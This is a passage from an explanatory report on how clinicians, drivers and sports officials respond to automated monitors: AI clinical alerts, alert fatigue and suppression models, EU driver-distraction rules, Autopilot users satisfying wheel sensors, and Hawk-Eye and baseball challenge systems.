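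Clinicians and drivers can also satisfy a monitor in different ways. A clinician can sometimes turn a red alert green by rewriting the note without changing the treatment. Drivers can't edit the record of a hard brake, so a better braking score usually means gentler braking. But they can improve what a sensor measures while keeping habits it doesn't detect. Someone who brakes gently while texting will trigger fewer recordings, so a supervisor will have fewer chances to notice the phone.

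AI Consult's flags also offer more help than a flashing light does. They give a reason and a suggested action before the patient leaves, so the clinician can correct the mistake. The light gives no explanation, and the driver can only avoid the next harsh movement. Watching the video with a supervisor provides the explanation, which may be part of why coaching worked when the lights did not.

### What trials of a few months can miss

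Ebert and colleagues found that safer driving continued for six weeks after the messages ended. Bell and colleagues also found less risky driving after the lights and coaching stopped, although the improvement in seat-belt use was no longer statistically significant. But the phones and cameras were still recording in both trials, so the results don't show whether safer driving would continue without monitoring.

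There is some reason to expect people to drive differently once monitoring ends. Ebert and colleagues cite a large study of insurance customers whose crash claims rose after monitoring ended, although they still had fewer claims than people who had never joined the program. The study didn't assign customers at random, but unlike the trials, it followed them after the recording stopped.

The driving trials also measured risky habits rather than crashes. The *FEEDBACK trial* in Australia is designed to compare crashes among drivers who receive colour-coded scores and payments with crashes among those who don't. Its researchers planned to recruit 3,610 drivers aged 18 to 20.

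Rare events are just as important in clinics. Korom and colleagues describe two patients who died during the 2025 study. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool. GPT-4o raised several red alerts calling for closer examination, but the clinician could not see them because the software was running silently. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician did have the tool. It raised red alerts in that case too, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Preventing a few such deaths could be enough to justify the tool, but a trial of this size could not measure that effect.

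A few months is also too short to learn whether clinicians' skills improve or decline. The fall in first-time red alerts suggests they learned something, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated advice could erode skills. Penda could test this by switching the tool off for randomly chosen clinicians after a year and comparing their care with that of clinicians who had never used it. Alert fatigue might grow as the tool becomes routine.

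None of these trials tested a monitor that retrains on the conduct it has changed. The trucking trial included a simpler version of this problem. As drivers learned to drive more gently, the manufacturer adjusted the triggers for coaching clips to keep the supply of clips steady. Drivers could therefore improve and still appear on video as often as before.

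## Hospital usage records and alert fatigue

The trials of AI Consult lasted a few months, but hospital software can log every alert and what the doctor did next for years. Most of these alerts come from written rules, such as a list of drugs that are dangerous together. The logs therefore show how people respond to flags in general, but people may respond differently to a system with a learned norm.

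Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and put the override rate at 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another.

An earlier review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), found a similar spread across many kinds of medication alert. In the 23 studies it covered, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Reviewers in the same study usually agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), so much of the spread probably comes from differences between hospitals, alerts and standards of judgement. A hospital can't use an average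 from such studies to tell whether its own doctors override too much.

The override rate also depends on how researchers measure it. Some count only clicks inside the alert, while others check the patient's chart for a later change. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that used both methods. Checking the chart roughly doubled the acceptance rate, and in one study raised it from 18% to 47%. But some of the doctors who changed an order might have done so without an alert.

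Logs can also count overrides as acceptances. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) covers 382 alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. Doctors there often cancelled an order after an alert, then placed it again within 48 hours. The log recorded 182 of the alerts as accepted, but the study's totals imply that at least 155 of those were overrides.

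### Why an override rate does not measure fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less appropriately to alerts because too many are irrelevant. An override alone doesn't show alert fatigue, because the alert may have been wrong. Park and colleagues studied 382 alerts in Seoul, and a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged only 28 (7.3%) relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, 340 of them appropriately. The overridden alerts included 15 of the 28 relevant ones. Doctors also followed eight irrelevant alerts that they should have overridden. The study deliberately covered 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, so the hospital's other alerts may have been more useful.

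A log would record a dismissed alert as an override whether or not the doctor had thought about it. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some valued alerts that they dismissed at once, because the alerts had reminded them to consider something. Others clicked without reading, and one compared it to whack-a-mole.

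Researchers have rarely specified how to measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found an operational definition of fatigue in only one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues propose a different measure. A hospital would first record how often its doctors respond appropriately to alerts, then look for a sustained fall from that baseline that other causes, such as a seasonal rise in workload, don't explain. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

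The measure has a weakness when most alerts are irrelevant, because correctly ignoring an alert counts as an appropriate response. The doctors in Seoul responded appropriately to 92.4% of alerts. If they had ignored every alert without reading it, they would have scored 92.7%, because 354 of the 382 were irrelevant. A hospital could avoid this problem by calculating the rate for only the relevant alerts. That rate was 13 out of 28 (46%), and it would have been zero if the doctors had ignored every alert.

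Ray and colleagues also argue that differences between types of alert can help to identify fatigue. If doctors were simply worn out, they should override every type at a similar rate. Their example is a study of American outpatient care by Karen Nanji and colleagues, whose results Poly and colleagues list by type:

| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
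| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug | 85.0% | 57% |

Doctors overrode interaction alerts less often than most other types, yet nearly all of those overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues suggest that doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions, or that the alerts did not make it clear. If so, making the severity clearer would help more than reducing the number of alerts, which could remove some that patients need.

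The argument is a good reason not to blame every override on fatigue, but different rates don't rule fatigue out. A tired doctor can learn to dismiss one type of alert by its title and still read another. One of the Australian doctors described doing this: "it's an ECG one, cancel". The kidney alerts also fit the argument less well, because doctors overrode them often and usually inappropriately.

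### What makes people stop responding

Alert fatigue is usually blamed on irrelevant alerts. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) reports that most of one system's alerts were accurate in content, but many didn't matter for the patient. If only one alert in fourteen is worth reading, as in Seoul, a doctor who stops reading alerts will be right to skip most of them.

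The same habit can be dangerous when a rare alert is right. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies that examined alerts from devices worn by patients, 30 of which found mostly negative effects. Staff exposed to many false alarms responded less, and some disabled the alarms, as some drivers do with warnings in their cars. Hussain and colleagues mention a 1997 plane crash before which air traffic controllers had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it went off so often for no reason.

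The total number of alerts also seems to matter. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) followed a single alert at UCLA's clinics through 55,649 visits over 41 months. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, and doctors could respond by recording a diagnosis, opening guidance or confirming that they had dealt with it. At first they responded in 50% to 60% of visits. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts per visit rose from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate fell gradually over the following months.

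Murad and colleagues found that doctors who had seen more than 720 alerts in the previous 90 days had 62% lower odds of responding than those who had seen fewer than 125. This is close to what Ray and colleagues propose to measure, which is a decline from a baseline. However, Murad and colleagues counted clicks and didn't assess whether each response was appropriate. A doctor who discussed treatment with the patient but ignored the alert counted as not responding.

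Repetition may be another cause. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York. More than a quarter of their reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders was about 10% lower for every extra five percentage points in a clinician's share of repeats, and 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit.

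Low acceptance may itself cause some of the repeats and reminders, since a reminder that a clinician doesn't act on may come back at the next visit. The UCLA records are stronger evidence that volume reduces responses, because the response rate fell after the number of competing alerts rose.

Doctors don't necessarily tire of an alert just because it is old. Ancker and colleagues found no steady decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders, and the UCLA response rate held steady for more than a year before the other alerts multiplied. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Those alerts may have been easier to ignore because recruitment helps researchers more than the doctor's own patient.

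There is less evidence that a heavy workload causes alert fatigue. Clinicians in the New York study who saw more patients or had more visits in a year accepted alerts about as often as the others. But annual totals don't show whether a doctor was rushed when an alert appeared. A doctor with few patients in a year might see all of them on one hectic day a week.

The evidence on bad timing comes mainly from interviews and examples. One Australian doctor complained that an alert to update the resuscitation plan appeared when the doctor opened a patient's chart to do something else. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert telling physicians to check which drugs a patient takes at home. The advice was sensible, but the alert appeared if physicians entered that part of the record before the pharmacists had finished their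 share of the work, when the physicians couldn't yet follow it properly.

### Severity, context and interruption

Many hospitals divide alerts into tiers by severity. Clinicians seem to like the principle. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), one said false alarms were tolerable when the danger was more serious. But Hussain and colleagues found that using tiers did not appear to increase acceptance of alerts, and neither did making doctors give a reason for an override.

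Labeling alerts by severity doesn't reduce their number, so the labels may help only if less severe alerts stop interrupting people. AMIA, an American association for medical informatics, goes further in *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025), advising hospitals to limit drug interaction alerts to severe risks.

Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert adds paperwork but little reliable information. Doctors often choose "will monitor", but Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases. A hospital that accepts the stated reason as proof that the override was sound could therefore miss many patients who may not have been monitored.

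Adapting alerts to the setting has better evidence. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which intensive-care units switched to a tailored set of drug-interaction alerts at different, randomly chosen times. The tailored set kept only the alerts that matter in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely. After the switch, the units gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, according to *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations*, a summary by HealthManagement.

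This result is more convincing than a lower override rate, because the count of dangerous combinations would include any that staff gave without seeing an alert. It still doesn't show how many patients avoided harm, and it can't reveal harm from combinations the researchers left off their high-risk list.

Software can also use facts about the individual patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) tests whether records that a patient has tolerated a drug can identify false allergy alerts. A filter based on these records wouldn't depend on whether doctors usually dismiss the alert. Its designers would need to check the records' dates, since a patient can develop an allergy to a drug they once tolerated.

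Other hospitals have tried interrupting doctors less. Hussain and colleagues compared 15 studies of pop-up windows with seven studies of alternatives, measuring acceptance by changes in the patient's chart. Doctors accepted 39% of the advice in pop-ups and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. The most promising alternative sent the alert to a pharmacist, who could discard it or raise it with the doctor.

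The studies didn't randomly assign hospitals to one approach or the other. The pharmacists mostly handled specific subjects, such as antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function, which may have made their advice easier to accept. Pharmacists also need time to read the alerts, so some of the burden moves to them.

A learned norm may reduce the burden by raising fewer irrelevant alerts. The rules in Seoul produced an alert for 10.5% of orders. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that MedGuard, a learned system, produced alerts on 2.28% of prescriptions and that doctors accepted 56.55% of those alerts. As with MedAware, a low alert rate can also mean that the system misses many errors.

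### Models that learn which alerts to hide

A hospital can also keep its existing alert rules and train a model to predict which alerts doctors will dismiss. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center did this with two years of records of staff responses to alerts. According to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), their model accurately predicted dismissals from patients' characteristics. If a hospital hides the alerts that such a model predicts doctors will dismiss, past dismissals become a learned norm, which may include dismissals made out of habit as well as those based on sound judgement.

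Accuracy at predicting dismissals is a poor guide to safety. In the Seoul sample, a model that predicted an override every time would be right in 93% of cases, and it would hide every relevant alert. A model that predicted each override perfectly would do much better, but it would still hide some alerts that matter:

| What the hospital hides | Alerts hidden | Alerts left | Relevant alerts left |
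|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 382 | 28 |
| Every alert doctors would override | 355 | 27 | 13 |
| Every irrelevant alert | 354 | 28 | 28 |

A perfect predictor of overrides would raise the share of relevant alerts from 7% to 48%, but it would also hide 15 relevant alerts. At first this would do no extra harm, because doctors were already overriding those 15. But with so few alerts left to read, doctors might start to notice those 15 if they were still shown. A filter based on relevance would hide almost as many alerts without hiding any relevant ones.

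Real models make mistakes, so they could also hide an alert from a careful doctor because colleagues tend to dismiss it. The training records may be misleading too. Of the alerts recorded as overridden in the Seoul log, 7.0% were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those recorded as accepted. A model trained on that log would have learned almost nothing about which alerts were relevant. Dismissals are probably more informative across a wider range of alerts, since Nanji and colleagues found that a high share of allergy overrides were appropriate.

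*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system can learn to withhold correct but difficult advice, which the paper calls suppression bias. In its invented example, a system advises 50 primary-care clinicians to start a drug that keeps people with heart failure out of hospital. Thirty-five override the advice because they don't feel confident starting the drug themselves, and many refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. A model that treats each response as a vote on whether the advice is good will learn to stop giving it.

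Their solution is to give more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area:

weight = β₀ + β₁ × skill

Skill runs from 0 to 1, and the designers choose β₀ and β₁. Suppose the 35 clinicians who override have a skill of 0.2, the other 15 have 0.9, and β₁ is 1. In a simple weighted vote with β₀ at 0.1, the overrides add up to 10.5 and the acceptances to 15, so the system keeps the advice. With β₀ at 0.5, the totals are 24.5 and 21, so the system drops it. The result depends on settings that can't be found in the override records.

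The method may also misjudge clinicians' skill. It rates them as skilled when its current model predicts their decisions well, so a doctor who rightly disagrees with the model may look unskilled. To guard against this, Singh and colleagues propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes. They acknowledge that if the most skilled clinicians share a mistaken habit, the weighting will strengthen it. They developed the framework while working on a live system, but have not yet reported tests of its predictions.

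Hiding an alert also removes the evidence that could show hiding it was a mistake. Doctors can't accept advice they never see, and if a patient later deteriorates, nothing in the record will link this to the missing alert. Overrides will fall even if the model hides the wrong alerts, so a low override rate could falsely reassure a hospital.

There is little evidence on the harm that occurs when such models suppress alerts that mattered. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes alert suppression based on doctors' past responses as feasible in single-site studies, but this does not show that it is safe. The wider literature has a similar gap, since only five of the studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes.

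A hospital could measure missed harms by having reviewers check the charts of patients whose alerts the model hid. It would need to check many charts, because even if reviewers found no missed harm in 300 randomly chosen hidden alerts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 cases for every 10,000 alerts hidden. The hospital could also keep showing doctors a small random share of the alerts the model would hide, to learn whether doctors had begun to find them useful. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend bringing back suppressed advice from time to time and checking it against guidelines.

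## Observation of drivers and sports officials under automated checking

Hospital logs record which button a doctor pressed, but not what the doctor was doing before the alert appeared. Researchers studying drivers have filled this gap with video of the cabin. Those studying tennis and baseball officials have used ball-tracking cameras, which also let them count the mistakes that nobody challenged.

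### From the camera to the warning

A distraction warning system uses a camera to film the driver's face. According to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (2026), the system tracks gaze and head position. Developers usually train a model to do this on pictures of many people whose true gaze direction is known. The software then works out which part of the car or the road the driver is looking at. If the driver looks at the wrong part for longer than a set limit, the car gives a warning.

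The learned estimate of where a driver is looking and the written limit on how long the driver may look away can fail independently. The model may misread a driver in sunglasses and warn someone who is watching the road. Even when the model is right, the limit may be too strict or too lenient. A driver who looks down for four seconds gets the same warning on an empty road as in heavy traffic. Training the model on more faces would help only with errors in estimating gaze.

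### The European limits

Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the European Union must have a distraction warning, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The limits come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023):

| Speed of the car | Longest look down before a warning | Distance the car covers in that time |
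|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h or more | 6 seconds | 33 metres at 20 km/h |
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres at 50 km/h |

Carmakers can apply the limits at lower speeds and extend them by up to 1.5 seconds when conditions make the driver hard to monitor. Any written threshold separates cases that are nearly alike, and here a driver at 49 km/h can cover 82 metres before the warning, much further than a driver at 50 km/h.

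The timer runs only while the driver looks at the lower part of the cabin, more than 30 degrees below eye level. This area includes the driver's lap and usually the gear shifter. It excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, the roof, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. The rule therefore doesn't require a warning for a driver who reads a phone held up in front of the windscreen, although carmakers may cover more than the minimum. A driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else also goes undetected under the rule.

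A quick flicker of the eyes must not restart the warning timer, but carmakers choose how long an interruption must last to restart it, with a minimum of 50 milliseconds. Suppose a carmaker chooses half a second. A driver could repeatedly look at a phone for 3 seconds and then at the road for 0.6 seconds, spending 83% of the time looking at the phone without getting a warning.

Before approving a car, the authorities have a test driver stare at a series of points, such as a knee, the glove box and the infotainment display. The car fails if it gives no warning for the same point in the first test and both repeats. The test driver wears no glasses or hat and has no beard, unless the carmaker agrees otherwise. This test counts missed warnings but not false ones. The rule requires carmakers to minimise false warnings and to document tests on a representative range of drivers, but it sets no maximum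 rate of false warnings.

The rule also forbids the system from identifying the driver and lets it keep only the data it needs to function. The flag is therefore meant for the driver rather than for an employer or insurer. Other countries may soon have similar limits, because in March 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a regulation based on the European one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

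Drowsiness is harder to define than looking down for a long time. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../...* (2021) require a warning when the driver reaches level 8 ("Sleepy, some effort to keep awake") on a nine-level sleepiness scale. The car has to infer this from signs such as wandering within the lane, or fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones. It may begin with a learning phase that adjusts its settings to the driver, creating a form of personal baseline.

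To validate such a system, the carmaker has at least ten people drive and rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. A warning counts as correct if the rating before or after it is 7 or higher. The cut-off is a written rule, but it is applied to people's judgements of themselves, so if tired people underestimate their sleepiness, a system that warns too late could still pass.

### Scores that compare drivers

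Insurers and fleet managers often reduce a driver's braking, speed, phone use and hours of driving to a single score. They can set the norm for that score in two ways, both using other drivers' data.

One way to score drivers is to rank them against each other. Suppose a fleet's drivers brake hard four times per 100 km on average, with a standard deviation of two. A driver who brakes hard eight times per 100 km is two standard deviations above the average and gets a poor score. This is a descriptive norm, so if the whole fleet follows other vehicles too closely, a driver who does the same gets an average score.

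The other method uses insurance claims. The insurer compares how past drivers behaved with whether they later made a claim, then gives low scores for the habits that came before claims. This can reveal a common yet dangerous habit, but it can also penalise people for their circumstances. If 6% of people who often drive at night make a claim each year, compared with 4% of everyone else, a nurse on night shifts will look 50% riskier, however carefully she drives.

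Under either method, a driver can improve the score without driving more safely, for example by speeding through a yellow light to avoid braking hard.

### What drivers learned in a month with Autopilot

Two studies from 2024 filmed drivers long enough to see habits form, though both used cars that are now old. In the first, *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used Autopilot or a similar system. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep a hand on the wheel and be ready to take over.

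Autopilot at that time monitored drivers only by sensing turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, the screen showed a reminder to turn the wheel slightly. Drivers who didn't respond heard a series of sounds, and if they still didn't respond, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, 98% of which ended at the first reminder. Their behaviour changed considerably within the month:

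| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts that began while a hand was on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers also ended the first reminders about 0.4 seconds sooner. Someone with only the car's alert log would have seen more reminders but faster responses and far fewer escalations, and might have concluded that the drivers had become more attentive.

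The video, however, showed that in the seconds around an alert, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things than they had in the first week. Around first reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers had learned how long they could do something else before they had to respond. In 126 cases they met the sensor's requirement with a knee or another part of the body. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), said in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people will behave this way if they learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

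The change also made the alerts more accurate. In the first week, 80% of alerts went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect, and 20% went to drivers with both hands off. By the fourth week, the hands-off share had risen to 57%. This positive predictive value rose because drivers were breaking the rule more often, although such a rise usually looks like an improvement in the monitor.

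The study was small and had no comparison group, and 12 of the 14 drivers were men. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts is weak evidence about the others. The researchers coded the video only around alerts, so it is unknown how attentive the drivers were during the rest of each trip.

The other study compared driving with and without automation. Cameras recorded how often 29 volunteers ate, groomed or used electronics while driving a 2017 Volvo S90 over four weeks. According to IIHS, they did so more often when Pilot Assist, Volvo's equivalent of Autopilot, was on. Volunteers who had the first two of three successive software versions became more distracted in the second half of the month. Those with the third, which had updated attention reminders, did not, but they were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had also begun recruiting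 people who drove more on highways, so they could not tell whether the update made a difference.

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would detect much of what the steering sensor missed, since a knee on the wheel cannot substitute for looking at the road. Neither study tested such a camera. Drivers could still learn how long they can look away before the system responds, as the Autopilot users learned the timing of the reminders, and glance up briefly before that limit.

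Drivers would also have less reason to avoid the European warning than a lockout. Mueller and colleagues note that regular users of these systems find reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike lockouts. The European rule requires only a warning, which the driver can end by looking up.

### False warnings and the off switch

Drivers can also switch the warning off. Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?* reports a representative survey of 1,584 British car owners by the consumer organisation Which? in January 2025. It found that 32% of drivers switched off attention or drowsiness monitoring at least some of the time. More switched off speed warnings (46%) and lane-keeping assistance (42%).

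Many drivers surveyed said that safety technology in general was annoying, distracting or even dangerous. The clearest examples of errors come from systems other than attention monitoring. Some cars, for instance, read a 3-tonne weight limit, written "3 t", as a speed limit of 30. The published results don't show how many people switched off attention monitoring because of false warnings and how many did so because they disliked correct ones. The survey also took place before the European distraction warning became compulsory in all new cars, so it can't show how drivers have responded to that rule.

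Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, told Passingham that the safest, most insurable car and the car with the fewest false interventions are often conflicting goals. A made-up example shows why a more sensitive system can protect fewer people:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Distractions it catches when on | 95% | 80% |
| Drivers who switch it off | 32% | 10% |
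| Distractions it catches among all drivers | 65% | 72% |

This assumes that the drivers who switch the system off are as distracted as everyone else. If they are more distracted, system A does even worse by comparison. An approval test that counts only missed warnings would still favour system A. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, planned for its tests from January 2026 to include more real-world driving and assess how driver-friendly the systems are.

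The European rule lets drivers switch off the distraction warning, but the car must turn it back on at the next start. This prevents drivers from disabling it once and forgetting about it. They could still get into the habit of switching it off every time they start the car, much as doctors with alert fatigue dismiss familiar pop-ups without reading them.

### Tennis line calls under Hawk-Eye

Tennis line calls are easier to check than a driver's attentiveness, because a ball lands either in or out. From 2006, many professional tournaments let players challenge a call. Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras, then showed on a large screen where the ball had landed and could overturn the call. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studies how officials' first calls changed once players could challenge them.

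At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye was recording where balls landed before players could challenge calls. The researchers could therefore apply the same measure to 109 matches in which players could not challenge and 589 in which they could, including calls that nobody challenged. Hawk-Eye's makers put its average error at 3.6 mm, which is small compared with a ball 67 mm wide.

Once players could challenge calls, officials more often called the balls closest to the line "in". For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points.

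The likely reason is that a mistaken "out" call is harder to correct. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the ball was out and the challenger wins the point. A mistaken "out" call stops play, so the chair umpire must judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. The players can dispute that decision too.

Officials don't seem to have aimed only to minimise reversals. Challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. On those figures, an official who wanted as few reversals as possible had a reason to call more balls out, but officials called fewer out. Within matches, officials also shifted their later close calls to avoid repeating a mistake that Hawk-Eye had just overturned, and the shift was larger after a mistaken "out" call.

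Tournaments didn't adopt challenges at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the shift. When Almog and colleagues compared only events that appeared in both periods, their overall measure of the shift fell from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant. But a leading official told them that nobody had instructed officials to call more balls in, and the within-match pattern doesn't depend on comparing different tournaments.

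In the study, the officials' overall error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 points lower with challenges, a difference that could be due to chance. This overall rate showed no sign that officials took less care once a machine could correct them, as some people had expected. But for serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 points.

The raw counts show how officials' behaviour and Hawk-Eye's corrections combined:

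| Mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | "In" | "Out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First calls, without challenges | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| First calls, with challenges | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| Mistakes left after challenges | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

If officials had kept making the same calls as before, and challenges had corrected the same share of each kind of mistake, 10.20 mistakes would have remained instead of 9.02. So the change in officials' calls made the system more useful than its designers could have predicted from the technology alone. This assumes the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad; if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much damage as a mistaken "out" call, the change would make the system less useful than predicted.

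A hospital monitor could shift errors in the same way. If doctors get an alert for leaving out a test but none for ordering an unnecessary one, a doctor who is in doubt will find it easier to order the test. There would then be fewer alerts, but patients would have more blood tests they didn't need.

### Baseball's strike zone

In baseball, when the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate, and a ball if it missed. In 2026 the top American league, Major League Baseball, began letting players challenge these calls. An automated system then makes the final decision. Each team can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice.

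The league first had to decide what the system should count as a strike. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traced seven years of experiments through documents, observation and interviews, including some with seven people at the league. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional box whose height depends on how the batter stands. An early automated system used such a box and called strikes on curveballs that only clipped the box. Umpires normally called those pitches balls, and players complained about the system's calls.

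The league therefore asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes. It replaced the box with a flat rectangle and moved the rectangle from the front of home plate to the middle, where fewer of those curveballs would cross it. The league based these changes on umpires' practice, but it chose the zone's top and bottom by trying several settings and watching the numbers of strikeouts and walks, because fans wanted more action. It settled on 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height.

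The finished zone differs from the one umpires had been calling. According to the *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison* by the MLBPA, the players' union, its top is 0.76 inches lower and its bottom 1.06 inches higher than the lines where umpires called strikes half the time. The umpires' zone was also roughly oval. The league took umpires' habits into account, but it wrote the zone as a rule instead of fitting it to their past calls.

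A model trained on those calls would have learned some habits that the league might not want to keep. Umpires called a larger strike zone when the pitcher was behind in the count of balls and strikes, and a smaller one when the pitcher was ahead. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that before 2026 star batters also generally got a smaller strike zone, which makes batting easier, than other batters did. A model that knew who was batting could have made this favour part of the official standard, which is an example of norm entrenchment.

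Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to 2026 and 8,447 challenges, 53.6% of which succeeded. In 2026, umpires moved the edge of their called zone closer to that of the automated zone, by more than the earlier trend predicted. But they did not become unusually better at telling apart pitches on either side of that edge, and their consistency continued to follow its earlier trend. The differences between star batters and others narrowed, but the count still affected umpires' calls.

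The errors changed in a way consistent with umpires having moved the edge of the zone inwards. Among pitches of the most common kind of fastball close to the edge, umpires called strikes on an average of 41.9% of those outside the automated zone in 2015–2025, but only 25.0% in 2026. They called balls on 15.3% of those inside it in the earlier period and 15.4% in 2026. For changeups, a slower pitch, that rate rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

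These figures make the umpires' earlier work look worse than it was, because before 2026 they weren't judging pitches by this zone. Sports Illustrated reports that the league's grading system had for years allowed umpires a two-inch buffer, so they had little reason to be exact at the edge. The new zone and the challenges also took effect at the same time for all umpires, so the study can't separate the effect of the threat of a challenge from the effect of the new definition.

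After the system corrected an individual call from ball to strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game. The researchers could not detect this effect at the start of the umpire's next game, but they could not rule out a small one.

*Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026) explains that in South Korea's top league a machine has called every ball and strike since 2024, the umpire hears each call through an earpiece, and nobody can challenge it. For 2025 the league lowered the top and bottom of the strike zone by 0.6% of the batter's height, about one centimetre for a batter 180 cm tall. Everyone could read the new numbers before the season. With a learned norm, nobody could have announced the change so precisely, because the standard would have moved only as the calls in the training data changed.

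### Better work and satisfied sensors

The Autopilot users responded to alerts faster, which was part of what the designers wanted, but they also used the time between alerts for other activities, which the designers did not want. A monitor's records may look the same whether people are doing the task better or only doing what the sensor checks for.

Researchers could distinguish the two because they had a measure the monitor didn't use. The Tesla study used video of drivers' eyes and hands, and the tennis study used the location of every ball, including those no player challenged. If the researchers had counted only overturned calls, they would have missed most of the officials' mistakes.

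Tennis is an unusually favourable case because the line is painted on the court. In baseball, cameras can measure where the ball went, but the league had to choose where the zone should be. Umpires' calls now match the machine's more often, but this is an improvement only if one accepts the new zone. A hospital system that learns from past orders has an even weaker standard to check against. If doctors' orders move closer to its predictions, the doctors may be forgetting fewer drugs, or they may be giving up justified exceptions to avoid alerts, and no physical measurement can show which.

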